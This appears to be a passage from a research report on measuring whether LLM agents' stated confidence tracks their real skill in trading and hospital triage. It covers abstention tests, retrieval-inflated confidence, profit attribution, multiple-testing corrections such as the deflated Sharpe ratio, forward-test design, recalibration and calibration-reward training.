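In the cryptocurrency, sports and weather tests, every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did. A program could therefore get a perfect score by declining whenever it saw "will", without understanding the questions. This shortcut makes high scores on those tests hard to interpret, but it can't explain why commitment rose with the amount of evidence, because the question's wording stayed the same.

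### Did the models' beliefs change?

Aggarwal argues that the panel changed the models' actions much more than their beliefs. Commitment rose by 48 points, but the average distance between the stated probability and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. An evaluator who looked only at the stated probabilities could easily miss the change in commitment.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the models were asked for a probability only if they chose to answer. The first average comes from about 30 forecasts and the second from 257, often by different models. In the smaller experiment that varied the number of indicators, the models also estimated their own predictive edge, and their estimates rose from 2.0 with no indicators to 14.1 with seven. The panels may therefore have raised the models' confidence as well as their willingness to answer. A better test would require a probability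 even when the model declines to answer.

A short instruction to judge, before acting, whether the question was knowable reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be "thorough and diligent" reduced it only to 47.6%, so the content of the instruction mattered. With the full panel, the models called the question unpredictable 90% of the time and hardly ever answered after saying so. Aggarwal did not find that the instruction measurably worsened performance on answerable questions.

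The instruction may have worked partly by suggesting the right answer. In pilot runs, adding an "unknowable" option or a reminder that 50% means a coin flip also suppressed the effect. The instruction is still just as useful to a trading firm, which can add it to every prompt. It would help less in triage, where the agent usually can't decline, and Aggarwal leaves such decisions to future work.

### Training a small model to decline

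Aggarwal then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included a detailed but useless panel, and Aggarwal paired them with cases whose panel settled the question. The model therefore couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

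The trained model made no forecast on any of the 40 share-price questions, whatever evidence it saw. With only 40 questions, that result is consistent with a true forecast rate of up to about 9%. The model answered all the matched questions that the data did settle.

To check whether the model had only learned to decline questions about the future, Aggarwal wrote another 240 questions. Some were about a predictable future event, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour. Others were about something unknown that had already happened, such as the roll of a covered die. The model declined none of the first kind and all of the second. A model that only declined questions about the future would have done the opposite. The model could still have relied on words such as "fair" and "covered", which often appeared in the unanswerable questions.

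Training worked reliably only when the response format allowed the model to reason. After each of six independent training runs, the model distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well to perfectly when prompted to reason first. When a strict format allowed only a decision and a probability, the results varied widely. The model often chose a pointless web search instead of declining, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 89% to between 46% and 78%. Across the versions trained on all 540 cases, confidence on answered questions averaged 84%, but only 57% of the answers were right.

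One run, whose training set left out 24 sports cases, did much worse. Under the strict format, the model made forecasts for all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions, and these were on average 18.5 points away from 50%. This may be partly because the training examples used only two probabilities, 10% and 90%, so none showed moderate confidence. Anyone who trains an agent this way should therefore test several runs in the exact format the agent will use.

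### Removing the evidence from trading agents

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. For options expiring the same day, the researchers removed price data over several time scales and measures of how each option's price responds to market changes from the agents' inputs. Completed orders fell from 29.5 to 4.4 per session, averaged over three models, and one model stopped trading in 95.8% of sessions.

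Returns didn't change significantly. This resembles Aggarwal's result, because the extra data affected whether the agents acted but had no detectable effect on how well they did. But an agent that declines to trade without basic information about an option may be behaving sensibly, so the fall in trading doesn't show that the data had only given the agents false confidence.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, came closer to testing appearance by giving agents news about the wrong company. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded 56 large US stocks, identified by aliases, in three market periods. In one version, the agents saw no headlines. In another, each stock with news received another stock's headlines, rewritten to use the alias of the stock that received them, so the agents still saw the usual amount and kind of news.

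Total returns were 0.3 percentage points lower without headlines (95% interval for the difference −3.4 to 2.7) and 2.2 points lower with the wrong ones (−5.3 to 1.1) than in 18 matching runs with the correct news. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the average quality of individual decisions didn't fall significantly either. Yet in the runs with correct headlines, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. This suggests that an agent's explanation is poor evidence that the information it cites improved its decision.

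News may still have had an effect in this experiment. Without headlines, the agents' worst five-day loss differed by 0.8 points (0.2 to 1.5) from that in the matching runs, which Wang interprets as a larger loss. With the wrong headlines, the difference was 0.6 points and not statistically clear. The intervals for returns are also wide enough to include a modest benefit from correct news. Wang didn't compare the agents' stated confidence, so the results can't show whether the wrong headlines made them as confident as the right ones.

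Some results suggest that agents do respond to evidence. *StockBench* (2025), a share-trading benchmark, found that returns fell as researchers removed news and then company fundamentals from the agents' inputs. *LiveTradeBench* found that delaying agents' trades harmed performance, which suggests that the agents were responding to current information. But comparisons of returns are noisy. Wang found that two runs of the same model differing only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, so it takes many runs to confirm that removing an input lowers returns.

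### A five-arm test for retrieved cases

A hospital or trading firm could apply these methods to an agent that retrieves past cases. The test below combines the designs above, none of which included all five of its conditions, or arms. The agent judges the same new cases in every arm, in a fresh conversation each time.

| Arm | What the agent sees | Prediction if it uses the cases well | Prediction if the cases only amplify its confidence |
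|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | The new case alone | Starting level of confidence and accuracy | The same starting level |
| Relevant cases | The closest matches, with their true results | Confidence and accuracy rise together, and the Brier score improves | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Random cases | The same number of cases, chosen at random | Little change, except for a possible shift towards the base rate | Confidence rises almost as much as with relevant cases |
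| Flipped results | The closest matches, with their results reversed | The forecast moves towards the reversed results by a reasonable amount, and accuracy falls | The forecast hardly responds to the results, but confidence still rises |
| Duplicates | One relevant case, repeated | Same forecast as when the agent sees that case once | Confidence rises with the number of copies |

The random cases should look plausible, such as random patients with chest pain when the agent is judging a patient with chest pain, or the same stock on random earlier dates when it is forecasting a stock. Patients with broken ankles would make the test too easy, since Aggarwal's models mostly declined when the panel belonged to a different asset. Plausible random cases still give some information about how often the event happens, so a small change in the forecast may be reasonable. The evaluator should also remove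 similarity scores and phrases such as "closest matches", because they would mislead even a careful agent.

In the flipped arm, the agent doesn't know that the results are false, so it should still update on them. Suppose a new patient has a 50% chance of deteriorating, and similar patients have the same outcome 70% of the time. One past case that deteriorated should raise the forecast to 70%, and if that result is flipped, the forecast should fall to 30%. An agent that moves to 95% and 5% relies too heavily on the past case, like the models that followed swapped labels in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. An agent that forecasts 80% both times has become more confident without using the result.

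Testers who flip a result must also change any notes that reveal the original, such as a trading agent's written reflection on its profit. Some reversed medical records will still look implausible, such as one in which a patient with a minor cut died within the hour. An agent that ignores such a record may be showing good judgment, so a clinician should remove these records before the test.

To test the effect of duplicates, the evaluator also needs a prompt that contains the case only once. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) made a similar comparison with 80 false claims about invented people. When three outlets instead of one carried an identical report, the share of claims accepted as true rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, two small models. The share for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically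 significant.

Adding a note that the three reports came from one wire story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to zero but made no significant difference for the two small models. A version of the duplicates arm that labels the copies as one episode would therefore show whether the agent can use that information. Shao and colleagues found that strong models can also make the opposite mistake, discarding independent evidence when instructed to count each source once.

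Evaluators should ask the agent for the probability of a defined outcome in every arm, rather than infer its confidence from the token probabilities of a long answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that copying retrieved text inflates a confidence measure based on token probabilities. Across 20 combinations of search tasks and models, questions classed as impossible received 82% to 97% of the highest confidence score. A case-based agent could also look more certain just because it repeats a past patient's notes.

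Aggarwal's other controls would be useful too. Asking the agent questions that the retrieved cases do answer, such as how many of the three patients entered intensive care, would test whether it can read them. The evaluator should also score trivial strategies: stating the base rate for everyone, marking everyone urgent, and copying the most common result among the retrieved cases. If the agent does no better than copying the most common result, the hospital could replace its judgment with a simple count. All five arms should use old records, because false or irrelevant cases could harm a patient if staff acted on the agent's advice.

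### Reading the results

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, an agent without past cases has an average confidence of 70% and is right 62% of the time. When given relevant past cases, its average confidence rises to 88%, but its accuracy rises only to 64%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 8 to 24 percentage points. The rise in confidence implies 180 more correct answers, but the agent gives only 20 more.

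Even the gain of 20 is uncertain. If the cases changed 60 wrong judgments to right and 40 right judgments to wrong, the standard error of the difference is about 10 patients, so the gain is only about two standard errors. The increase in overconfidence is much larger and would be easier to establish.

The random arm helps explain the increase. If random cases raise confidence to 85% and leave accuracy at 62%, then 15 of the 18 points come from seeing plausible cases, whether or not they are relevant. If random cases leave confidence at 71%, the agent is responding to something specific to the relevant cases but giving it too much weight. Correcting the agent's probabilities might then be enough, provided the relevant cases also improve its AUROC. If they don't, the hospital has little reason to show them to the agent.

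*The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports a similar increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy, in an exploratory analysis of agents with limited means of checking their answers. Their average confidence was 45.5% and their accuracy was 32.5%. When they first received an incorrect suggestion, confidence rose to 69.2% but accuracy rose only to 34.0%, so the gap grew from 13 percentage points to about 35.

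## How can a track record show skill and not luck or larger bets?

Two trading agents buy the same ten stocks on the same day and sell them a month later. The first puts 2% of its capital into each stock and the second puts in 10%. The market rises and the stocks gain 5% on average, so the first agent earns 1% on its capital and the second earns 5%. The second agent ranks higher on the leaderboard because it bet more, although it chose the same stocks and had no better information.

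### Splitting a profit into exposure, direction and size

An agent's trade log holds enough information to separate these effects. For each trade, let d be +1 for a bet on a rise and −1 for a bet on a fall, s the stake, r the share's return and m the market's return over the same period. The share's excess return is x = r − m, and s̄ is the agent's average stake. The total profit is the sum of d × s × r, which splits exactly into three parts:

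- Exposure = the sum of d × s × m
- Direction = s̄ × the sum of d × x
- Size = the sum of (s − s̄) × d × x

Exposure is what the agent would have earned by placing the same bets on the whole market. Direction is what its choices would have added if all its stakes had been equal, and size is what it gained or lost by staking more on some trades than on others. Some shares usually move more than the market, so analysts multiply m by the share's beta, which is the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves 1%. The example below uses a beta of 1.

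| Trade | Stake | Share's return | Market's return | Profit | Exposure | Excess return in the agent's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a rise | $10,000 | +6% | +4% | $600 | $400 | +2% |
| Bet on a rise | $2,000 | +1% | +2% | $20 | $40 | −1% |
| Bet on a fall | $4,000 | −3% | +1% | $120 | −$40 | +4% |
| Bet on a rise | $8,000 | +2% | +5% | $160 | $400 | −3% |

The agent made money on all four trades, $900 in total, but $800 of that came from exposure. The average stake was $6,000 and the last column adds up to 2%, so direction contributed $120. Size reduced the profit by $20. An agent that staked five times as much would multiply all three parts by five, so we should divide each part by the total amount staked before comparing agents. The two agents at the start of this section then have identical results.

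Profit from exposure can reflect skill if the agent predicts when the market will rise and holds more shares beforehand. To check this, we can split the profit from exposure again. The agent's average bet on the market was $4,000 and the market's returns add up to 12%, which gives $480. The other $320 came from betting more in the periods when the market rose most, but four trades are far too few to show that this was skill.

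Wang used a more thorough version of this method, a regression that removes the return from exposure to the market, smaller companies, growth stocks and recent winners, and leaves a remainder called alpha. None of the 91 runs of six models had a statistically significant alpha. When the return was split into parts, exposure accounted for 78% of them in the median run. All six models did better than the market in 2022, when it fell by 18.6%, but on average they had only 44% of their money in shares. Their timing was poor in the 2020 crash. They held 69% in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

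The split can also show why a change to an agent seemed to help. In a pilot, Wang added four risk rules to the prompts of three models, and their summed daily returns rose by 9.0 points. Of that, 4.6 points came from how much stock the agents held on average, 3.7 from when they held it, and 1.0 from which stocks they chose. The overall gain is doubtful, because in a repeat with one model and two random seeds, the same rules lowered the return by 7.5 points on average, with an interval from −23.1 to 6.2.

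### Do the larger stakes go to the better trades?

If an agent's confidence carries information, its larger stakes should go to trades that turn out better. In the four-trade example they didn't, since equal stakes would have earned $20 more. To test whether such a gain or loss could be chance, we keep the trades and their results fixed and shuffle the stakes among them. In 13 of the 24 possible orders, including the real one, the agent earns at least the $100 it made beyond its market exposure, so its choice of stakes was no better than a random one.

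With a longer log, a program can randomly shuffle the stakes among the bets 10,000 times and count how many shuffles earn at least as much as the agent did. If fewer than 5% do, the agent probably placed larger stakes on better bets.

The evaluator should measure each stake as a share of the agent's capital at the time before shuffling. Otherwise, the agent will look more confident in later trades just because its account has grown. An agent may also sensibly stake less on Bitcoin than on an electricity company because Bitcoin's price swings more, so the evaluator should shuffle stakes only among assets with similar volatility. If the agent bets heavily on everything on certain days, those trades will tend to win or lose together, so the evaluator should shuffle each day's stakes as a block.

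An agent can pass the shuffle test and still be overconfident. If it stakes 40% of its capital on its better trades and 20% on the others, it will score well for ranking the trades correctly, even though both stakes may be far above the Kelly amount. The test measures discrimination, so the evaluator has to check calibration separately.

Showing skill also takes many bets. Suppose an agent makes 200 even-money bets, half with small stakes and half with large ones, and wins 52% of the small bets and 58% of the large ones. The six-point difference has a standard error of about seven points. A difference of that size would need about 1,100 bets to reach two standard errors.

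Wang ran a related test that kept the stakes the same but replaced every holding with a random share from the same sector, 200 times for each run, and compared the returns. An agent with no skill would land at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents averaged the 48th. This tests the agent's choice of shares, whereas shuffling the stakes tests its confidence in those choices.

### Comparing triage at equal referrals

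In triage, referring more patients has the same effect as betting more money. An agent that marks everyone urgent finds every emergency. The model in Ay and colleagues' study missed fewer brain complications than the specialists for a similar reason.

Comparing both sides at the same number of referrals solves this problem. The table shows a hypothetical department with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are emergencies. The simple rule scores patients on their age and vital signs.

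| Who chose | Patients referred | Emergencies found |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 200 | 35 |
| Agent, using its own threshold | 350 | 42 |
| Agent, 200 patients with the highest stated risk | 200 | 33 |
| Simple rule, 200 highest scores | 200 | 30 |

The agent found seven more emergencies than the nurse by referring 150 more patients. With 200 referrals each, the agent found two fewer than the nurse. If the agent gives many patients the same risk estimate and the cut-off falls among them, the evaluator should choose among the tied patients at random, repeat this many times and average the results.

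The nurse's lead of two patients could also be luck. Suppose the agent found six emergencies that the nurse missed, and the nurse found eight that the agent missed. The standard error of the difference is √(6 + 8), or about 3.7 patients, which is more than the gap itself. If the two disagree on a fifth of emergencies, a hospital would need about 320 emergencies to show that the agent finds 75% of them and the nurse finds 70%. At the rate in this example, that means about 6,400 patients. The hospital also has to follow up the patients staff sent home, or it will miss emergencies that only the agent flagged.

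The right number of referrals depends on the harm of a missed emergency and on how many patients the staff can see, so winning a comparison at 200 referrals doesn't show that 200 is the right number.

### How many trades does it take?

An agent that flips a coin wins half of its even-money trades. After n independent trades, its hit rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For a hit rate h to stand two standard errors above one half, we need

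h − 0.5 = 2 × 0.5/√n, which gives n = 1/(h − 0.5)².

| Hit rate | Independent trades needed | Time at one trade per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10,000 | 40 years |
| 52% | 2,500 | 10 years |
| 55% | 400 | 19 months |
| 60% | 100 | 5 months |

Even these figures are optimistic. An agent with a true hit rate of 52% will, through bad luck, fall short of two standard errors in about half of all 2,500-trade tests. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 5,000 trades.

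Making more trades each day helps less than it seems to, because share prices tend to move together. By Kish's formula, ten trades on the same day with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones, so at that rate 2,500 independent trades would still take nearly four years. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, all using the same model and trading the same 12 coins. The 7.5 million model calls on record all come from those three weeks in one market.

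A hit rate doesn't measure how much the agent wins or loses each time, so investors usually prefer the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. If returns are independent and normally distributed, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y after y years. A Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, therefore takes about four years to be two standard errors above zero, and a ratio of 0.5 takes about 16.

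In Wang's results, a single run covered about a year and had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points in the annual alpha, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach statistical significance. The lack of a significant alpha in any single run is therefore weak evidence against skill. The average over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests that the agents had little if any real edge on average.

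### The best of many attempts

These calculations assume that someone tested one agent. A developer might instead try every combination of five prompts, four models and five retrieval settings, which makes 100 agents, and report the best. An agent with no edge reaches two standard errors about 2% of the time, but among 100 independent agents with no edge, the chance that at least one does is 90%.

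Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how good the best of N such strategies will look on average, in standard errors:

0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard errors on the normal curve and e is about 2.718. The answer is 1.57 for ten strategies and about 2.5 for 100. If each of 100 coin-flipping agents makes 2,500 trades, we should therefore expect the best to win about 52.5% of them, more than an agent with a genuine 52% edge would typically win.

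More data lowers the Sharpe ratio that luck can produce, but slowly. Bailey and colleagues calculate that after 45 independent attempts on five years of prices, the best strategy is likely to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of the strategies has an edge. They also warn that holding back some of the data for a final check doesn't account for the number of attempts. Each time an agent fails that check and its developer changes the prompt and tries again, that counts as another attempt.

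### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this idea into a correction for a strategy that someone picked from many. It compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck would probably have produced:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, such as per day, and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the luck benchmark, which equals the result of the previous formula times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all attempts. The remaining terms allow for returns that don't follow a normal curve. Skewness, g₃, is negative when large losses are more extreme than large gains, and kurtosis, g₄, is high when extreme returns are common. Φ converts the result into a probability.

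For example, a strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over five years of roughly normal daily returns. If it was the only strategy tried, the luck benchmark SR₀ is zero and the formula gives 99.6%. If it was the best of 100 independent strategies, the annual SR₀ is about 1.13 and the formula gives only 56%, below the 95% minimum that analysts usually want.

That 56% is the probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the luck benchmark would have done worse than this one, not the probability that this strategy has skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this kind of confusion among five common errors in the use of Sharpe ratios.

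The correction depends on an honest count of attempts. If the developer reports only ten of the 100, the figure rises from 56% to 87%. Counting near-copies separately makes the penalty too harsh, because 100 versions of a prompt that lead to almost the same trades are closer to one attempt than to 100. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of independent attempts. In *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), the best of 901 rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated figure of 42%. Many of those rules were probably similar, so the penalty may have been too harsh. But a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 would need a track record of about 50 years to reach two standard errors above zero, even if it were the only one tried.

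The formula also treats each day's return as independent of the last, although volatile days tend to cluster. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this. No formula can correct for a crash that is missing from the record, so an agent that collects small gains while risking a rare, enormous loss will have a good Sharpe ratio until that loss occurs.

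The correction also doesn't remove market exposure or detect leakage in a backtest. An agent that held shares through a long market rise could pass easily, so it is better to apply the formula to the returns left after removing that exposure. According to Ren and colleagues, the studies of trading agents in their survey don't report the deflated Sharpe ratio.

### Designing a forward test

In a forward test, the developer commits to one agent before the outcomes exist. There is then only one attempt to judge, and the model can't have read about the results. The idea is older than language models. Bailey and colleagues describe two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later.

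In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read company news could predict share prices. They wrote down their hypotheses and selection rules before analysing any data, then froze the plan and code with a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone edits a file. They kept the prices for January to July 2026 sealed until then. Their own model's forecasts had rank correlations of 0.055 and 0.065 with the day's price moves in the two quarters of 2025 that they used for selection, but 0.020 in the sealed period, which was not clearly different from zero.

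Dehkordi and colleagues had logged 545 attempts by the time they evaluated their trading strategies, and the highest deflated Sharpe figure was 2.4%. They then searched for conditions under which the forecasts might work better. Eight of 75 combinations of model and condition passed a strict rule on the 2025 data, and trading strategies based on them had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. In 2026, five of the eight reversed direction and the other three had little effect.

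Sealing past prices does not make this a full forward test, because the commercial models came out in October 2026 and their training data may have covered the test period. Hiding company names didn't rule out an advantage from that data, because the models could still pick the right company from four candidates 62% to 74% of the time, while guessing from the amount of news alone was right 28% of the time. Dehkordi and colleagues have therefore registered a further test on news published after the models' release, but they have not yet run it.

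A trading firm or hospital could register a test along these lines:

| Fix before the test starts | Trading | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time limit | The share beats the index over the next ten trading days | The patient dies or enters intensive care within 24 hours |
| From probability to action | A formula for the stake, with costs included | A fixed number of referrals per 100 patients |
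| Comparison | The index, equal stakes and a simple trend rule | The nurse and a vital-signs score, at equal referrals |
| The agent | Model version, prompt, tools and case store | The same |
| Number of cases | 5,000 independent trades for a 52% hit rate | 6,400 patients for the five-point advantage above |
| Range of conditions | Rising, falling and turbulent markets | Several hospitals |

A trend rule is a hard benchmark to beat. In Wang's 2026 period, a rule that followed moving averages earned 19.0%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. The trading score should also start from a price the agent could have paid. In Dehkordi and colleagues' study, the commercial models' readings matched the price move between one day's close and the next day's opening, but not the move after the opening. A score that starts at the previous close would credit the agent with a profit it could not have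 earned.

Freezing the case store takes more thought than freezing the model. If the store grows during the test, the agent changes between the first month and the last. The tester can either keep the store fixed or register a rule for adding cases and save a dated copy of the store for each decision. A fixed store makes the result easier to interpret, but a growing store is closer to how most firms would use the agent.

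The plan should also say how many times each agent will run, and the report should include every run, even those that crashed. When Wang compared each run's decisions with random choices, seven of the 91 runs landed above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th. Someone who published only those seven could make a convincing case for skill. Researchers should also log who has access to the results, including AI assistants. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose that their AI research assistant saw two statistics from the test period before they designed their later exploratory analysis, and that this influenced the design.

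Testing in several conditions matters because the same rule can help in one market and hurt in another. In Wang's experiments, telling an agent to keep half its money in cash raised its return by 24.3 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, when prices rebounded. A test in only one of those years would have led to the wrong general conclusion. Similarly, data on 10,000 patients from one hospital can't show how results vary between hospitals. If an agent had only an even chance of beating the nurses at each of five hospitals, it would beat them at all five by luck about once in 32 tests.

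### When the model is replaced before the test ends

Making 2,500 daily trades takes ten years, and few developers will keep the same model that long. By the time such a test confirms an edge, the agent will be out of date. Ren and colleagues point out that hosted models can also change during a test because vendors update them. Dehkordi and colleagues checked for this by repeating earlier requests and comparing the answers.

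The objection is much weaker for triage. A department that sees 200 patients a day will see 6,400 in about a month, and their outcomes within 24 hours are known a day later. The test could therefore finish well before the next model arrives.

A trading firm can partly address this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, which no vendor can change or withdraw, though it may have to accept a weaker model. It can also test the whole procedure, including a registered rule for when to switch models. *When Agents Trade* offers some support for this second approach, since it found that the agent's design affected results more than the model did. But Ren and colleagues describe a live test in which the ranking of models changed from quarter to quarter, so a record earned with one model is only a rough guide to how the next will perform.

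A firm can also run the old and new models on the same cases for a while. If they make the same call 98% of the time, their hit rates on those cases can differ by at most two percentage points. A drop of that size would leave an agent that wins 60% of its trades with most of its edge, but it could leave one that wins 52% with none.

Overconfidence is usually much quicker to detect than skill. If an agent states 70% confidence in every trade and wins only 52%, the 18-point gap will typically reach two standard errors after about 26 independent trades. A firm can therefore reject a badly overconfident agent within weeks, but would need years to confirm that an agent has a small edge.

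## Can training make an agent's confidence follow its results?

A hospital or firm that finds its agent overconfident can correct the stated probabilities afterwards or train the model to state better ones. Correction is easier and works on commercial models that users can't retrain, but training can change which cases get high confidence as well as how high the numbers are.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

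To recalibrate an agent, we collect its past forecasts and their outcomes, fit a rule that turns stated probabilities into observed frequencies, and apply the rule to new forecasts. Platt scaling uses a rule that raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to a power and multiplies the result by a constant. For example, the triage agent's 90% forecasts came true half the time, and its 10% forecasts came true 10% of the time. Taking the square root of the odds and dividing by three changes 9 to 1 into 1 to 1, or 50%, and leaves 1 to 9, or 10%, unchanged.

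Temperature scaling uses only the power, so it cannot move a forecast across 50%. Isotonic regression uses the same pooling procedure as CORP.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) compared these methods on 11 small models. One of them, Gemma3-1B, got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right, and its ECE was 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.52, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers.

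Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction can change this, because it leaves the ranking of cases the same. Any cut-off on the corrected scale therefore selects the same cases, with the same errors, as some cut-off on the original scale. Isotonic regression can lose information because it can give different forecasts the same confidence level. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to about five.

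An agent that discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers has to withhold many right ones to avoid mistakes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

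A correction doesn't always need much data. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that, on mathematics questions, isotonic regression often worked with only 50 examples. But the wrong method can make calibration worse. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin raised one model's expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from 0.18 to 0.23, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.03.

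### When the patients or the market change

A correction depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Shen chose confidence thresholds that kept errors below 20% on the science questions, then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models' error rates exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues found that corrections often worked when transferred from one dataset or model to another, but not in reverse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one method that worked well on familiar questions did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

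The same thing happens within a single hospital over time. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model, which was not a language-model agent, estimated each child's chance of admission from triage data. Adding up the day's probabilities gave a forecast of how many beds the hospital would need.

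Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but the average error in its daily bed forecast rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would have badly underestimated the problem. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was 1.8 beds. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly over the five years. An agent whose advice influences admissions would be harder to maintain this way, because its advice would have affected some of the admissions in the new training data.

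*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, the overall risk rises or falls but the risk factors keep their relative importance, so resetting the model's baseline is enough. In structural drift, the relative importance of the factors changes and the model needs refitting. The study's model overestimated deaths in the last fifth of the period but still ranked patients well by risk, which suggests level drift.

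Resetting the baseline can also help in trading. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, gave the week's headlines to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, and asked every Friday whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would be lower four weeks later. Over 87 weeks, Jev's forecast probability of a fall averaged 48%, but the index fell only 38% of the time. Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the forecasts worse, probably because the 87 forecasts overlap and cover only about 22 separate four-week periods.

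Zając and Dyrek then shifted Jev's forecasts so that their average matched how often the index had fallen since 1990. The shift needed no outcomes from the test period and lowered the ECE from 0.101 to 0.015. The Brier score was then 0.236, about the same as the 0.235 from always forecasting the base rate. Jev had no detectable skill before or after the shift.

The effect on simulated profit was still large. A fund that staked half the Kelly amount earned 3.1% a year with the original forecasts and 14.5% with the shifted ones, while holding the index earned 15.3%. The fund kept almost all its money out of shares with the original forecasts and put 98% of it in with the shifted ones. The correction raised profit because it made the agent invest much like an index fund while the market was rising, and it would have cost money in a long decline.

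### Training with a scoring rule

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many problems and strengthens the outputs that earn a high reward. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model has no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

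y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score, a model earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly, because that makes the last term zero. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

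The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score brings this problem back even with that reward, because the log score's penalties are larger. An honest answer at 60% confidence would then average 0.60 in reward minus 0.67 in penalty, or −0.07, which is less than the zero earned by an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence.

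Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require two facts. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. The table compares RLCR with two alternatives: rewarding correctness alone, and training a second model to judge the first one's answers.

| Method | ECE, AUROC on the training task | ECE, AUROC on six other tests |
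|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 |

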